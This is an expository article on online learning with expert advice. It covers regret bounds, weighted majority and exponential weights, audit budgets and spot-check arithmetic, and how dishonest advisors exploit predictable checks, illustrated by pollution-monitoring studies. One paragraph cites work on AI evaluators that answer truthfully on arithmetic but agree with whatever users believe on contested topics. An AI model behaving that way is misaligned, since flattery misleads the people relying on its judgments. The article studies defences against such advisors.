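# Choosing among advisors of uncertain trustworthiness when few answers can be checked

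## The problem: whose advice to follow when few answers can be checked

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, the part of machine learning and game theory that deals with decisions made one after another. A decision-maker faces a long series of questions. Several advisors recommend an answer to each one, and the decision-maker must act without knowing which of them, if any, deserves trust. An advisor can be any source of recommendations, such as a doctor, a credit-rating agency, a weather model or an AI system. The literature calls advisors "experts", though the theory doesn't require them to know anything. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, trace the problem back to the mathematicians Hannan and Cover. They also describe the worst case that most of the analysis assumes, in which an adversary controls the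 experts and tries to make the decision-maker do badly.

In the classical version of the problem, the decision-maker learns the right answer after every decision, as with a forecast of tomorrow's rain. Much advice is harder to check. Confirming a diagnosis may take a biopsy, and confirming a factory's emissions report takes a visit with instruments. In such cases the decision-maker can make only a limited number of checks. A check is a trusted observation of the right answer to one question (also called a label, query or audit), and the budget is the number of checks allowed over the whole run.

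### The game and how to keep score

Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, set out the game with optional checks for yes/no questions. Each round goes like this:

1. The environment fixes the right answer and the advisors' recommendations. The decision-maker sees only the recommendations.
2. The decision-maker picks an answer, possibly with the help of a coin flip.
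3. The decision-maker chooses whether to spend a check on this question.
4. A wrong answer costs the decision-maker 1 and a right answer costs 0. Each advisor's recommendation gets a score in the same way, whether or not anyone has seen the truth.

The penalty in the last step is called the loss. It adds up even on questions that nobody checks, where it goes unseen. Castro and colleagues assume nothing about where the right answers come from, so an opponent could choose them.

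The running example has 16 advisors, 10,000 yes/no decisions and 500 checks. The decision-maker learns the truth about one decision in twenty and never learns it about the other 9,500. But each check grades all 16 advisors at once, so 500 checks produce 8,000 graded recommendations.

The standard measure of success is regret, the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss of the single advisor who did best over the whole run. Write $L_T$ for the decision-maker's loss after $T$ rounds and $L_{i,T}$ for the loss of advisor $i$. Then

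$$R_T = L_T - \min_i L_{i,T}.$$

If the best advisor makes 400 mistakes and the decision-maker makes 520, the regret is 120.

Regret is a more useful measure than a count of mistakes because no rule can guarantee few mistakes. If coin flips settle the right answers, every rule and every advisor gets about 5,000 of the 10,000 wrong on average. A bound on total loss that held even then would be too loose to be useful in any other case. A bound on regret can hold in every case because it allows more mistakes when good advice is lacking. When every outcome is revealed, a method called exponential weights, which shrinks an advisor's weight after each mistake, keeps expected regret to the order of $\sqrt{T \log N}$ for $N$ advisors. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) stresses that this guarantee holds for any set of advisors, including ones who change their behaviour in response to what has happened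 so far, which matters when advisors may be hostile.

Regret is still a limited measure. If the best of the 16 advisors is wrong 3,000 times, a decision-maker with a regret of 120 is wrong 3,120 times. Regret equals the total number of mistakes only if one advisor is never wrong. The comparison is also with a single advisor for the whole run, so it doesn't account for one advisor being good on tax and another on medicine. Regret also counts all mistakes equally, which makes it a poor fit where a single mistake could be ruinous.

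### How advisors go wrong

An honest advisor can be consistently wrong. A doctor who trained on old guidelines, for example, will repeat the same mistake with every similar patient. Other advisors make occasional random mistakes, which are equally likely on any question. Random mistakes are easier to deal with, because averaging over many advisors cancels much of the error if their mistakes are independent, and a sample of an advisor's past answers is a fair guide to future ones.

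An advisor's past answers don't reliably predict its future ones if it lies when it benefits from lying. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements at the same plants. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low ones.

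Other dishonest advisors give good advice until they have earned trust, then exploit it. In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru point out that a system that guards against this by keeping lapses on record for a long time also shuts out newcomers, and honest participants who had a bad spell through no fault of their own.

Sometimes the track record itself is false. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists several ways to falsify it. A party can take over someone else's identity and reputation, or return under a new name after misbehaving ("whitewashing"). Accomplices can submit false scores to raise one party's reputation or damage another's. The decision-maker may then be applying a sound rule for learning from track records to false ones.

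The same list includes collusion and sybils, or clones, which are many false identities run by one party. Clones undermine any method that counts how many advisors give each answer. If nine of the 16 advisors are one person under nine names, that person decides every majority vote. Clones don't undermine the benchmark in the definition of regret, because one good advisor is enough to set a high standard.

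An untrustworthy advisor is hardest to detect when they are honest on some subjects only. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) study evaluators of AI systems who, for example, answer arithmetic questions truthfully but agree with whatever the user believes on contested topics. They argue that no method can recover from this using the advice alone when the dishonest evaluators may be the majority on the contested topics.

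A small version of the argument applies to the running example. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 questions concern one contested subject, on which six advisors always give one answer and the other ten give the opposite. Either the six are right or the ten are. The advice is the same in both cases, so a decision-maker who never checks must behave the same way in both, and every answer that is wrong in one case is right in the other. However the decision-maker averages the advice, the mistakes in the two cases add up to 2,000, so in at least one case the decision-maker should expect 1,000 or more.

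Majorities are often right, but that is an assumption about the world, and it fails when clones or a shared bias produce the majority. Here, a single check on the contested subject is enough to decide between the two camps, because they never mix. Noisy answers require more checks, and in Ghasemi and Crowley's analysis the number scales as the inverse square of the gap between the better and the worse action.

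### What a check can do

In the game of Castro and colleagues the check comes after the decision. It buys information and repairs nothing.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) considers checks made before a decision is acted on. An AI system proposes a decision with a confidence score, and an expert either reviews the proposal, correcting it if it is wrong, or lets it through unseen. Because a check can now correct an error as well as detect it, the aim becomes to audit as seldom as possible while keeping the share of errors that slip through below a chosen limit. That limit has to be achievable with the number of checks available. If a system errs on 1,000 of 10,000 decisions, 500 checks can correct at most half of those errors, and only if every check lands on one.

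In other settings, the truth appears only after certain actions. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money, so it has to risk a loan to check the advice rather than pay an inspector. If an advisor keeps warning against sound applicants and the bank keeps rejecting them, the bank never gets evidence against the advisor.

The questions to check can also be chosen at random. In Ghasemi and Crowley's setup, each round has a fixed probability of an audit. In the running example, a 5% probability gives 500 checks on average, but the total typically differs from that by about 22. A decision-maker who cannot exceed 500 checks should instead randomly select exactly 500 of the 10,000 questions.

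Real schemes mix these types. Gibbs and colleagues audit every proposal whose confidence score falls below a moving threshold, and they also audit the rest with a small "spot-check" probability. They see an error only if they audit the proposal, so without spot checks a confidently wrong system could stay wrong indefinitely, and no one could tell from the log of audited decisions.

### The arithmetic of random spot checks

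Start with an advisor who lies on a fraction $f$ of questions, and suppose that an honest advisor would never be wrong, so that one wrong answer is proof. A check on a randomly drawn question misses the lies with probability $1-f$, and $m$ independent checks all miss them with probability

$$(1-f)^m.$$

For an advisor who lies on 1% of questions, this probability falls below 5% once $m$ exceeds $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$, so 299 checks catch such an advisor with 95% probability. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of questions, so 299 are enough for ten thousand questions or ten million.

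Using the full budget of 500 checks lowers the chance that an advisor who lies in 1% of its answers escapes detection to 0.7% (slightly less if no question is drawn twice). *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, uses the same arithmetic to verify that a storage company still holds a client's file. If the company has corrupted 1% of 10,000 blocks, asking for proof of 460 random blocks has a more than 99% chance of detecting this.

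They also warn that small corruptions get through. In the running example, an advisor who lies on ten of the 10,000 questions has a 61% chance of escaping all 500 checks, and one who lies once has a 95% chance. As an approximation, $m$ clean checks rule out lie rates above about $3/m$ with 95% confidence, so an advisor who passes all 500 checks could still have told about 60 lies. Catching several liars takes only a little more checking than catching one, because every check tests all the advisors. If all 16 advisors lie 1% of the time, 574 checks will catch every one of them with 95% probability.

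In practice, honest advisors make mistakes too, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that an advisor is dishonest, and we have to estimate each advisor's error rate instead. An honest advisor with 95% accuracy will get about 25 of 500 checked questions wrong. An equally able advisor who also lies on 1% of questions will get about 30 wrong, but luck alone moves these counts by about five.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the price of that. It says that the average of $m$ independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, and the same holds for falling short. Suppose an advisor's accuracy is either 95% or 90%, a gap of $\Delta = 0.05$. Put the cutoff halfway, at 92.5%. To land on the wrong side of it, the observed accuracy has to stray from the true one by $\Delta/2$, so the probability of a wrong verdict is at most

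$$e^{-2m(\Delta/2)^2} = e^{-m\Delta^2/2}.$$

To push this down to a chosen level $\delta$, it is enough to take

$$m \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this takes 2,397 checks, nearly five times the budget. Halving the gap to 2.5 points quadruples the number to 9,587, almost the entire run. The same formula applies when comparing two advisors on the same questions. Castro and colleagues find the same one-over-gap-squared factor in the number of checks their method uses when one advisor is consistently better than the rest.

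Hoeffding's figure is a cautious guarantee because it allows for the largest possible variance. Advisors who are right at least 90% of the time vary much less than that. By a direct binomial calculation, about 300 checks are enough to tell 95% from 90% at the same error level, which is well within the budget. Near 50% accuracy, a five-point gap takes roughly 1,100. The number of checks still grows with the inverse square of the gap, and telling 95% from 94% takes more than 5,000 even by the binomial calculation.

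The small gaps in accuracy that take the most checked answers to detect also add the least regret, at least as long as the advisors' accuracy doesn't change. Following a 94% advisor instead of a 95% one for the whole run leads to about 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 answers.

### When the advisor can see the check coming

All of these figures assume that the advisor doesn't know which questions will be checked. If the decision-maker checks every twentieth question and a dishonest advisor knows it, the advisor can answer those 500 truthfully and lie on any of the other 9,500. The probability of detection is then zero, and checking more questions raises it only if they include some that the advisor lies about.

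Even partial foresight about which questions will be checked helps a dishonest advisor avoid being caught. An advisor who tells 100 lies on questions that each have a 5% chance of being checked has a 0.6% chance of never being caught. If the advisor can pick out questions with only a 1% chance of being checked, that rises to 37%, even though the average rate of checking across all questions may be the same.

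Air pollution in the United States offers a real test, because many official monitors measure particulates only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around these monitors on monitored and unmonitored days. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days on average. The gap exceeded 7% where a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and it was almost zero where the county's air had recently been good. There was no gap around sites that measure every day, and the gap disappeared when a six-day monitor was retired. It is hard to think of an innocent cause that would follow a six-day schedule and stop when the monitoring did.

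The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with its own analysis. Fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on days when monitors that run every third day were off. Of the sites with worse air on their off days, 18% would have gone from meeting the standard to breaching it after accounting for the gap. The inspectors did not accuse any particular site of cheating, but they recommended that the EPA restrict access to the schedule, and the agency agreed.

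They also found a gap of about 4% at sites that are supposed to measure daily, on days when those monitors were offline. A published calendar cannot explain this gap. The inspectors noted that state and local agencies have the opportunity to switch monitors off when they expect a bad day. This is a separate weakness, because choosing the days at random gives no protection if the party being checked can cancel the check.

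Advisors can safely know how often answers are checked, as long as they don't know which ones will be. The simplest safeguard is to draw the answers to check at random after the advisors have given them. Knowing the rate can even deter lying. If each answer has a 5% chance of being checked, an advisor can expect to lose by lying once the penalty exceeds twenty times what the lie gains. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) gives a method for learning how often to audit when the auditor does not know in advance what mix of agents it faces.

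In an experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues had independent agencies repeat a random sample of each auditor's measurements at half of the 473 plants. Everyone knew that the probability of such a visit was 20%, but nobody knew when one would come. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The experimenters also assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and, in the second year, tied their pay to accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the visits achieved alone. The drop wasn't simply the result of better auditors, since many of the same people were also working for untreated plants at the time and reported less truthfully there.

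## Weighted voting when every outcome is revealed

Suppose for now that the decision-maker in the running example learns the right answer after each of the 10,000 decisions, instead of after only 500. Advisors can still lie, but the decision-maker discovers every lie within one round. The theory is most complete in this setting, and many methods for scarce checks, including those of Castro and colleagues, are variations on the rules that work here.

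### Halving

An optimistic starting assumption is that one of the 16 advisors never errs, though the decision-maker doesn't know which one. The decision-maker keeps a list of the advisors who have made no mistakes so far and follows the majority of that list. After each outcome is revealed, the decision-maker removes everyone who was wrong.

Whenever the decision-maker makes a mistake, at least half of the list was wrong, so the list shrinks to half its size or less. The perfect advisor never leaves it. A list of $N$ names can shrink by half at most $\log_2 N$ times before a single name is left, so the number of mistakes $M$ satisfies

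$$M \le \log_2 N.$$

With 16 advisors, the decision-maker makes at most four mistakes, because each mistake removes at least half of the remaining list, taking it from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. This limit is the same for 10,000 decisions or ten million, and it holds however the other 15 advisors behave. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, credit Barzdin and Freivalds with studying this type of scheme in the early 1970s.

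A coalition can force all four mistakes by splitting the list evenly each time, if the decision-maker always breaks ties the wrong way. Brânzei and Peres (2018) show in *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert* that the best randomised rule makes only $\log_4 N$ mistakes on average in the worst case, which is two for 16 advisors. It follows the majority with probability $1+\log_4 x$, where $x$ is the majority's share of the list. The decision-maker therefore tosses a fair coin when the list splits evenly, and follows a three-quarters majority 79% of the time.

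Halving depends on having an advisor who is never wrong. One mistake removes an advisor for good, and if all 16 are right 95% of the time, the list will almost certainly be empty within 200 questions. The decision-maker could then put everyone back on the list and start again. But the decision-maker can make five mistakes in each such cycle, and a cycle ends once every advisor has made just one. If the best advisor errs 400 times in the whole run, the decision-maker could err 2,004 times.

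### Weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth reduce an advisor's influence after a mistake instead of removing it. Every advisor starts with a weight of 1. The decision-maker adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the heavier side. Once the correct answer is revealed, the decision-maker multiplies each wrong advisor's weight by a fixed factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The halving algorithm is the special case $\beta = 0$.

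The proof of the mistake bound tracks the total weight $W$ of all the advisors, which starts at $N$. If the decision-maker errs, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, and that part shrinks by the factor $\beta$. The new total is therefore at most

$$\frac{W}{2} + \beta\,\frac{W}{2} = \frac{1+\beta}{2}\,W.$$

After $M$ mistakes by the decision-maker, the total is at most $N\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^M$. It also can't be smaller than the weight of any one advisor. If the best advisor has made $M^*$ mistakes, that advisor's weight is $\beta^{M^*}$, so

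$$\beta^{M^*} \le N\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^M.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $M$ gives the bound:

$$M \le \frac{\log_2 N + M^*\log_2(1/\beta)}{\log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 1/2$, the bound is about $2.41\,(M^* + \log_2 N)$. If the best of the 16 advisors makes 400 mistakes, the decision-maker makes at most 973. The best choice of $\beta$ for these numbers, near 0.85, lowers the bound to 869.

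The bound also improves when several advisors are good. If $k$ of the $N$ advisors make at most $M^*$ mistakes each, the surviving weight is at least $k$ times as large, and $N/k$ replaces $N$ in the formula. The bound therefore depends on the share of the starting weight that belongs to good advisors.

For every choice of $\beta$, the bound is more than twice the best advisor's total. The factor of two is unavoidable because the rule is deterministic. An opponent who knows the rule can predict the decision-maker's next answer and arrange for the other answer to be right. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, illustrate this with two advisors, one who always says yes and one who always says no. Against any deterministic rule, the opponent can make the decision-maker wrong in all 10,000 rounds, while one of the two advisors is right in at least 5,000.

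### Exponential weights

The remedy is again to randomize. The weights work as before, with the factor $\beta$ now written as $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each round, an advisor's weight is multiplied by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss in that round. The loss can be anything from 0 to 1, so a half-right answer can count as half a mistake.

The vote share of an answer is the fraction of the total weight held by the advisors who recommend it. The decision-maker picks each answer with a probability equal to its vote share, instead of always taking the answer with the larger share. This is the same as drawing one advisor at random, in proportion to weight, and following that advisor's recommendation. An opponent may know all the weights but has to choose which answer is right before the draw. When the weight splits evenly, the opponent can now cause a mistake only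 half the time.

If the decision is itself a number, such as a probability of rain, the decision-maker can announce the weighted average of the advisors' numbers instead of choosing at random. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the same bound for this version, provided that the loss is a convex function of the decision.

Here are four rounds with four advisors, A to D. The learning rate is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so each mistake halves an advisor's weight. This rate is too high for a long run, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

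| Round | Weights before (A, B, C, D) | Advice (A, B, C, D) | Truth | Chance of a mistake | Weights after (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | yes, no, no, no | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | no, no, yes, yes | no | 1/2.5 = 0.40 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 3 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | no, yes, yes, yes | yes | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | no, yes, yes, yes | no | 1/1.5 = 0.67 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 |

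In round 2, for example, C and D say yes and have a combined weight of 1 out of 2.5, so the decision-maker says yes with probability 0.40. The correct answer is no, so the chance of a mistake is also 0.40.

Over the four rounds, the decision-maker expects 0.75 + 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.67 = 2.32 mistakes. Advisor A, the best of the four, made one mistake, so the expected regret is 1.32. A now holds half of the total weight, although it was outnumbered three to one in three of the four rounds. Halving would have failed on the same sequence because it would have kept only A after round 1 and then removed A in round 3.

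### Deriving the bound

The total weight in the table falls from 4 to 2.5, then to 2, 1.5 and 1. The largest proportional drop comes in round 1, when a mistake was most likely. In general, if the decision-maker's expected number of mistakes is large, the total weight must fall a long way, but it can't fall below the best advisor's weight.

To make this precise, write $p_t$ for the chance of a mistake in round $t$, $\bar L_T$ for the sum of these chances over $T$ rounds, and $L^*$ for the best advisor's total loss. The total weight starts at $W_0 = N$ and ends no lower than the best advisor's weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. So

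$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} \ge -\eta L^* - \ln N.$$

In a single round, the ratio $W_t/W_{t-1}$ is the average of $e^{-\eta\ell}$ over the advisors, with each advisor counted in proportion to its weight. Hoeffding's lemma, which also underlies the inequality for spot checks, puts a limit on the logarithm of such an average when the losses lie between 0 and 1:

$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \le -\eta p_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

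Adding this up over all the rounds gives

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} \le -\eta \bar L_T + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

The lower limit can't exceed the upper one. Putting them together and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound on expected regret:

$$\bar L_T - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The term $\ln N/\eta$ accounts for the loss from learning which advisors are good, and it is large if the weights move slowly. The term $\eta T/8$ accounts for the loss from overreacting to individual mistakes, and it grows throughout the run. For the table, with $N = 4$, $T = 4$ and $\eta = \ln 2$, the bound is 2.35, above the actual 1.32.

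### Choosing the learning rate

The sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$. The bound then becomes

$$\bar L_T - L^* \le \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With 16 advisors and 10,000 decisions, the best learning rate is about 0.047 and the bound is 118 extra mistakes. At this rate, each mistake reduces an advisor's weight by only 4.6%, so about 15 mistakes halve it.

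Modest errors in the learning rate do little harm. A rate twice or half as large as the best one raises the bound by a quarter, to 147, but a rate of 1 raises it to 1,253. At extremely high rates the decision-maker in effect follows whichever advisor has the best record so far, which can fail badly. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an example in which two options take turns being good, timed so that the current leader always fails in the next round. Someone who follows the leader loses almost every round, while each option loses only about half of them.

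The formula for the best rate depends on the length of the run. A decision-maker who doesn't know the length in advance can use $\sqrt{8\ln N/t}$ in round $t$, so that the rate falls as the run goes on. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that this at most roughly doubles the bound, to about 236 in the running example.

Knowing that the best advisor is good helps more. They prove that if the decision-maker knows $L^*$ and sets the rate accordingly, the expected regret is at most

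$$\sqrt{2L^*\ln N} + \ln N.$$

If the best advisor makes 400 mistakes, this comes to 50, so the decision-maker expects at most 450 mistakes in total, compared with the limit of 869 for weighted majority. If the decision-maker doesn't know $L^*$, adjusting the rate to the best record so far gives a bound roughly twice as large.

These bounds all apply to regret averaged over the decision-maker's random choices, so an unlucky run can exceed them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the actual regret exceeds the bound of 118 by no more than $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$. At 95% confidence, this adds 122 and raises the bound to 240.

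In the 1950s, Hannan found a randomised strategy whose average regret vanishes over time, but its regret grows in proportion to the number of options, whereas the regret of exponential weights grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Littlestone and Warmuth published the first version of weighted majority in 1989, and Vovk published a closely related method the next year. In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1995) extended the approach to any bounded loss and called it Hedge. They also used it to derive AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. Earlier work had mostly compared the decision-maker's loss with the best advisor's as a ratio. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) gave the first precise bounds on the difference. Cesa-Bianchi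 and Lugosi's 2006 book combined this work with parallel results in game theory and information theory.

### Why no rule can do much better

Some regret is unavoidable. In the earlier case where coin flips settle the right answers, every rule and every advisor averages about 5,000 mistakes. If all 16 advisors flip coins too, their mistake counts vary with a standard deviation of 50, and the luckiest will make about 88 fewer mistakes than average. Every possible rule therefore has an expected regret of about 88.

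The same argument gives the general result. The best of $N$ independent draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations from the mean when $N$ is large, and the standard deviation here is $\sqrt{T}/2$. Their product is $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, which equals the upper bound. For large $N$ and $T$, no rule can improve on exponential weights in the worst case, even by a constant factor. With 16 advisors the approximation is rough, and the best possible guarantee is between 88 and 118.

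Pure noise therefore accounts for about three quarters of the bound. Hostile advisors can raise expected regret at most about 30 mistakes above what honest coin-flippers would cause, however they coordinate. They can raise the total number of mistakes by far more if none of them gives good advice.

Whether regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$ also depends on how errors are scored. If the advisors give probabilities and the loss is the squared error, some rules keep regret to at most a fixed multiple of $\ln N$, however long the run. For yes/no mistakes, the guarantee is useful only over a fairly long run. The bound of 118 over 10,000 decisions amounts to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, but over 100 decisions the bound is 12, or 12 percentage points.

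### What the guarantee means when advisors are hostile

The derivation doesn't depend on how the advisors arrive at their advice. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues model the problem as a game against a single opponent, who has seen everything so far and chooses both the advice and the right answers. The guarantee therefore holds even if 15 of the 16 advisors collude. If the remaining advisor is honest and makes 400 mistakes, the decision-maker will make at most 518 on average.

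Suppose the 15 colluders give the wrong answer every time, and the honest advisor is always right. A majority vote would be wrong in all 10,000 rounds. With exponential weights and the learning rate of 0.047, the colluders hold less than half the weight after 58 rounds, and the expected number of mistakes is about 59, nearly all of them in the first 100 rounds. Colluders can do more damage by mixing good advice with bad, especially if they know the learning rate, but they can't push the expected regret above 118.

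This protection holds even if the colluders know the weights, the learning rate and every past decision, as long as they can't predict the next random draw. If they can predict it, the rule is effectively deterministic, and an opponent who also controls the right answers can make the decision-maker wrong every time.

The guarantee also depends on one advisor being good for the whole run. If one advisor is excellent for the first 5,000 questions and then takes a bribe, and another only becomes reliable after that, the best single advisor may be mediocre overall. Littlestone and Warmuth propose a version of weighted majority in which the decision-maker stops cutting an advisor's weight once it has fallen to a small fraction of the average, so an advisor with a bad past can regain influence quickly. The number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of those made by the best advisor in each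 stretch, plus a term of order $\log N$ per stretch. The decision-maker doesn't need to know when each stretch begins.

**Clones.** If 1,000 clones join the original 16 advisors and all 1,016 start with equal weight, the bound rises from 118 to

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000 \times \ln 1{,}016}{2}} \approx 186.$$

A million clones would raise the bound to 263. With 1,000 clones, the bound is 206 if the decision-maker doesn't expect them and keeps the learning rate meant for 16 advisors. So the 1,000 clones, which would control a simple majority vote, add fewer than 100 mistakes to the bound.

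Although the total increases only slightly, the early rounds go badly because the clones begin with 98% of the weight. If they and the 15 other colluders are always wrong, a perfect honest advisor doesn't outweigh them until after 93 rounds, even at the rate tuned for 1,016 advisors. That delay is short when every outcome is revealed, but it would use almost a fifth of the checks if only 500 were available.

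The 1,000 newcomers do harm by reducing the honest advisor's share of the starting weight from 1 in 16 to 1 in 1,016. Starting weights don't have to be equal, however. Freund and Schapire treat them as prior beliefs, and the bound then uses $\ln(1/q)$ instead of $\ln N$, where $q$ is the best advisor's share of the starting weight. If the decision-maker could tell that the newcomers were one party and gave them a single advisor's share to split, the bound would be 119. Because this is hard to tell, some methods make newcomers earn their influence. Clones of a good advisor do no harm, since they raise the good advisors' share.

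If one party controls all 16 advisors and has them all give the same wrong answer every time, the decision-maker makes 10,000 mistakes but has zero regret, because no advisor did better. The decision-maker can guard against this by adding, for each advisor, an imaginary one who always gives the opposite answer. One of each pair must be right at least half the time. Doubling the number of advisors to 32 raises the bound on regret only to 132, so the decision-maker can expect at most 5,132 mistakes whatever happens. That limit is still slightly worse than the 5,000 mistakes expected from flipping a coin for every answer. Weighting lets the decision-maker use good advice, or advice so bad that its opposite is good, but it can't create information that no advisor provides.

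**Single large losses.** The guarantee covers only the total loss, not the loss on any one decision. An advisor who has been right 9,000 times, while the others have often erred, holds nearly all of the weight and can use it to mislead the decision-maker on the most important question. This counts as one mistake, well within the allowance of 118. Giving the important question a larger loss doesn't solve the problem, because the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If a mistake on one decision loses a thousand times as much as a mistake on any other, the bound on regret becomes about 118,000, which is far more than the 10,999 a decision-maker would lose by getting every question wrong.

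## One malicious advisor who knows the weighting rule

The regret bound limits the harm that hostile advisors can do, but it doesn't show how they would do it or how close to the limit they could get. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a case simple enough to solve, with one honest advisor and one malicious one. The honest advisor is right with probability $\mu$ in each round, independently of earlier rounds. The malicious advisor knows the right answer, the honest advisor's accuracy and both weights, but not whether the honest advisor will be right in the current round. It chooses in each round whether to lie.

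The decision-maker learns every outcome and uses exponential weights with a fixed factor $\beta$. The loss in a round is the vote share of the wrong answer. If the malicious advisor holds a share $\rho$ of the weight, a round can go four ways:

| Malicious advisor | Honest advisor | Loss | Malicious advisor's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| lies | right | $\rho$ | falls to $g(\rho)$ |
| lies | wrong | 1 | stays at $\rho$ |
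| tells the truth | right | 0 | stays at $\rho$ |
| tells the truth | wrong | $1-\rho$ | rises to $g^{-1}(\rho)$ |

Here

$$g(\rho) = \frac{\beta\rho}{\beta\rho + 1 - \rho},$$

and $g^{-1}$ reverses the same step. The share moves only when the two advisors disagree, because if both are wrong, both weights shrink by the same factor. So a lie costs trust only when the honest advisor is right, and the truth earns trust only when the honest advisor is wrong.

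Averaged over whether the honest advisor is right, the expected loss is $1-\mu+\mu\rho$ when the malicious advisor lies and $(1-\mu)(1-\rho)$ when it tells the truth. If the malicious advisor has no weight ($\rho=0$), both equal $1-\mu$, the honest advisor's error rate. The malicious advisor does lasting harm only if it keeps the average loss above $1-\mu$.

### A schedule of lies fixed in advance

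The crudest plan is to lie every time. With $\beta = 1/2$ and equal starting weights, each round in which the honest advisor is right cuts the liar's share of the weight, from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/5, 1/9 and so on. Each of those rounds also adds the liar's share at the time to the loss. The total is about 1.26 extra mistakes, even over a million rounds.

The advisor can do more damage with a cleverer schedule of lies, but Etesami and colleagues prove that if it must commit to the schedule at the start, the extra loss over $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$, so the average loss per round still tends to $1-\mu$. Under the schedule they recommend, the advisor mixes lies and truths in the first half of the run, lying in a fraction $1-\mu$ of rounds, and then lies in every round of the second half.

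The mixture in the first half keeps the malicious advisor's record level with the honest one's on average, but the honest advisor's luck soon pushes the malicious advisor's share of the weight towards 0 or 1. When the share is near 0, the malicious advisor has almost no influence. When it is near 1, the decision-maker copies an advisor who lies in a fraction $1-\mu$ of rounds, which is no worse than following the honest advisor. The malicious advisor gains from this schedule only while the weights are close to balanced, which happens in a shrinking fraction of rounds.

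Exponential weights hold up well against an attacker who can't react, since almost all the damage Etesami and colleagues measure comes from the honest advisor's own errors. They call the rule "not very robust" because a naive liar does nearly as much damage as a sophisticated one, but that seems the wrong way to read the result.

### Lying while trusted

*Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) gives a strategy for a malicious advisor who can react instead of depending on luck. The strategy uses only two levels of trust. The advisor lies when its share of the trust is at the higher level, $\rho$, which lowers the share to $g(\rho)$. It then tells the truth until the share returns to $\rho$, and lies again.

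To find the average loss, we need the fraction of rounds spent at each level. Suppose the share is $\rho$. If the honest advisor is right, the lie costs trust and the next share is $g(\rho)$. If the honest advisor is wrong, the share stays at $\rho$. Now suppose the share is $g(\rho)$. It stays there if the honest advisor is right and returns to $\rho$ if the honest advisor is wrong. At either level, then, the next share is $g(\rho)$ with probability $\mu$ and $\rho$ with probability $1-\mu$. The long-run average loss is

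$$(1-\mu)(1-\mu+\mu\rho) + \mu(1-\mu)\bigl(1-g(\rho)\bigr) = 1-\mu+\mu(1-\mu)\bigl(\rho-g(\rho)\bigr).$$

The last term is the lasting gain, and it is always positive.

If $\mu = 0.6$, $\beta = 1/2$ and the starting share is 1/2, one exposed lie lowers the share to 1/3. The gain is therefore $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 1/6 = 0.04$, and the average loss is 0.44 instead of 0.40. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected number of mistakes is 4,400 instead of 4,000.

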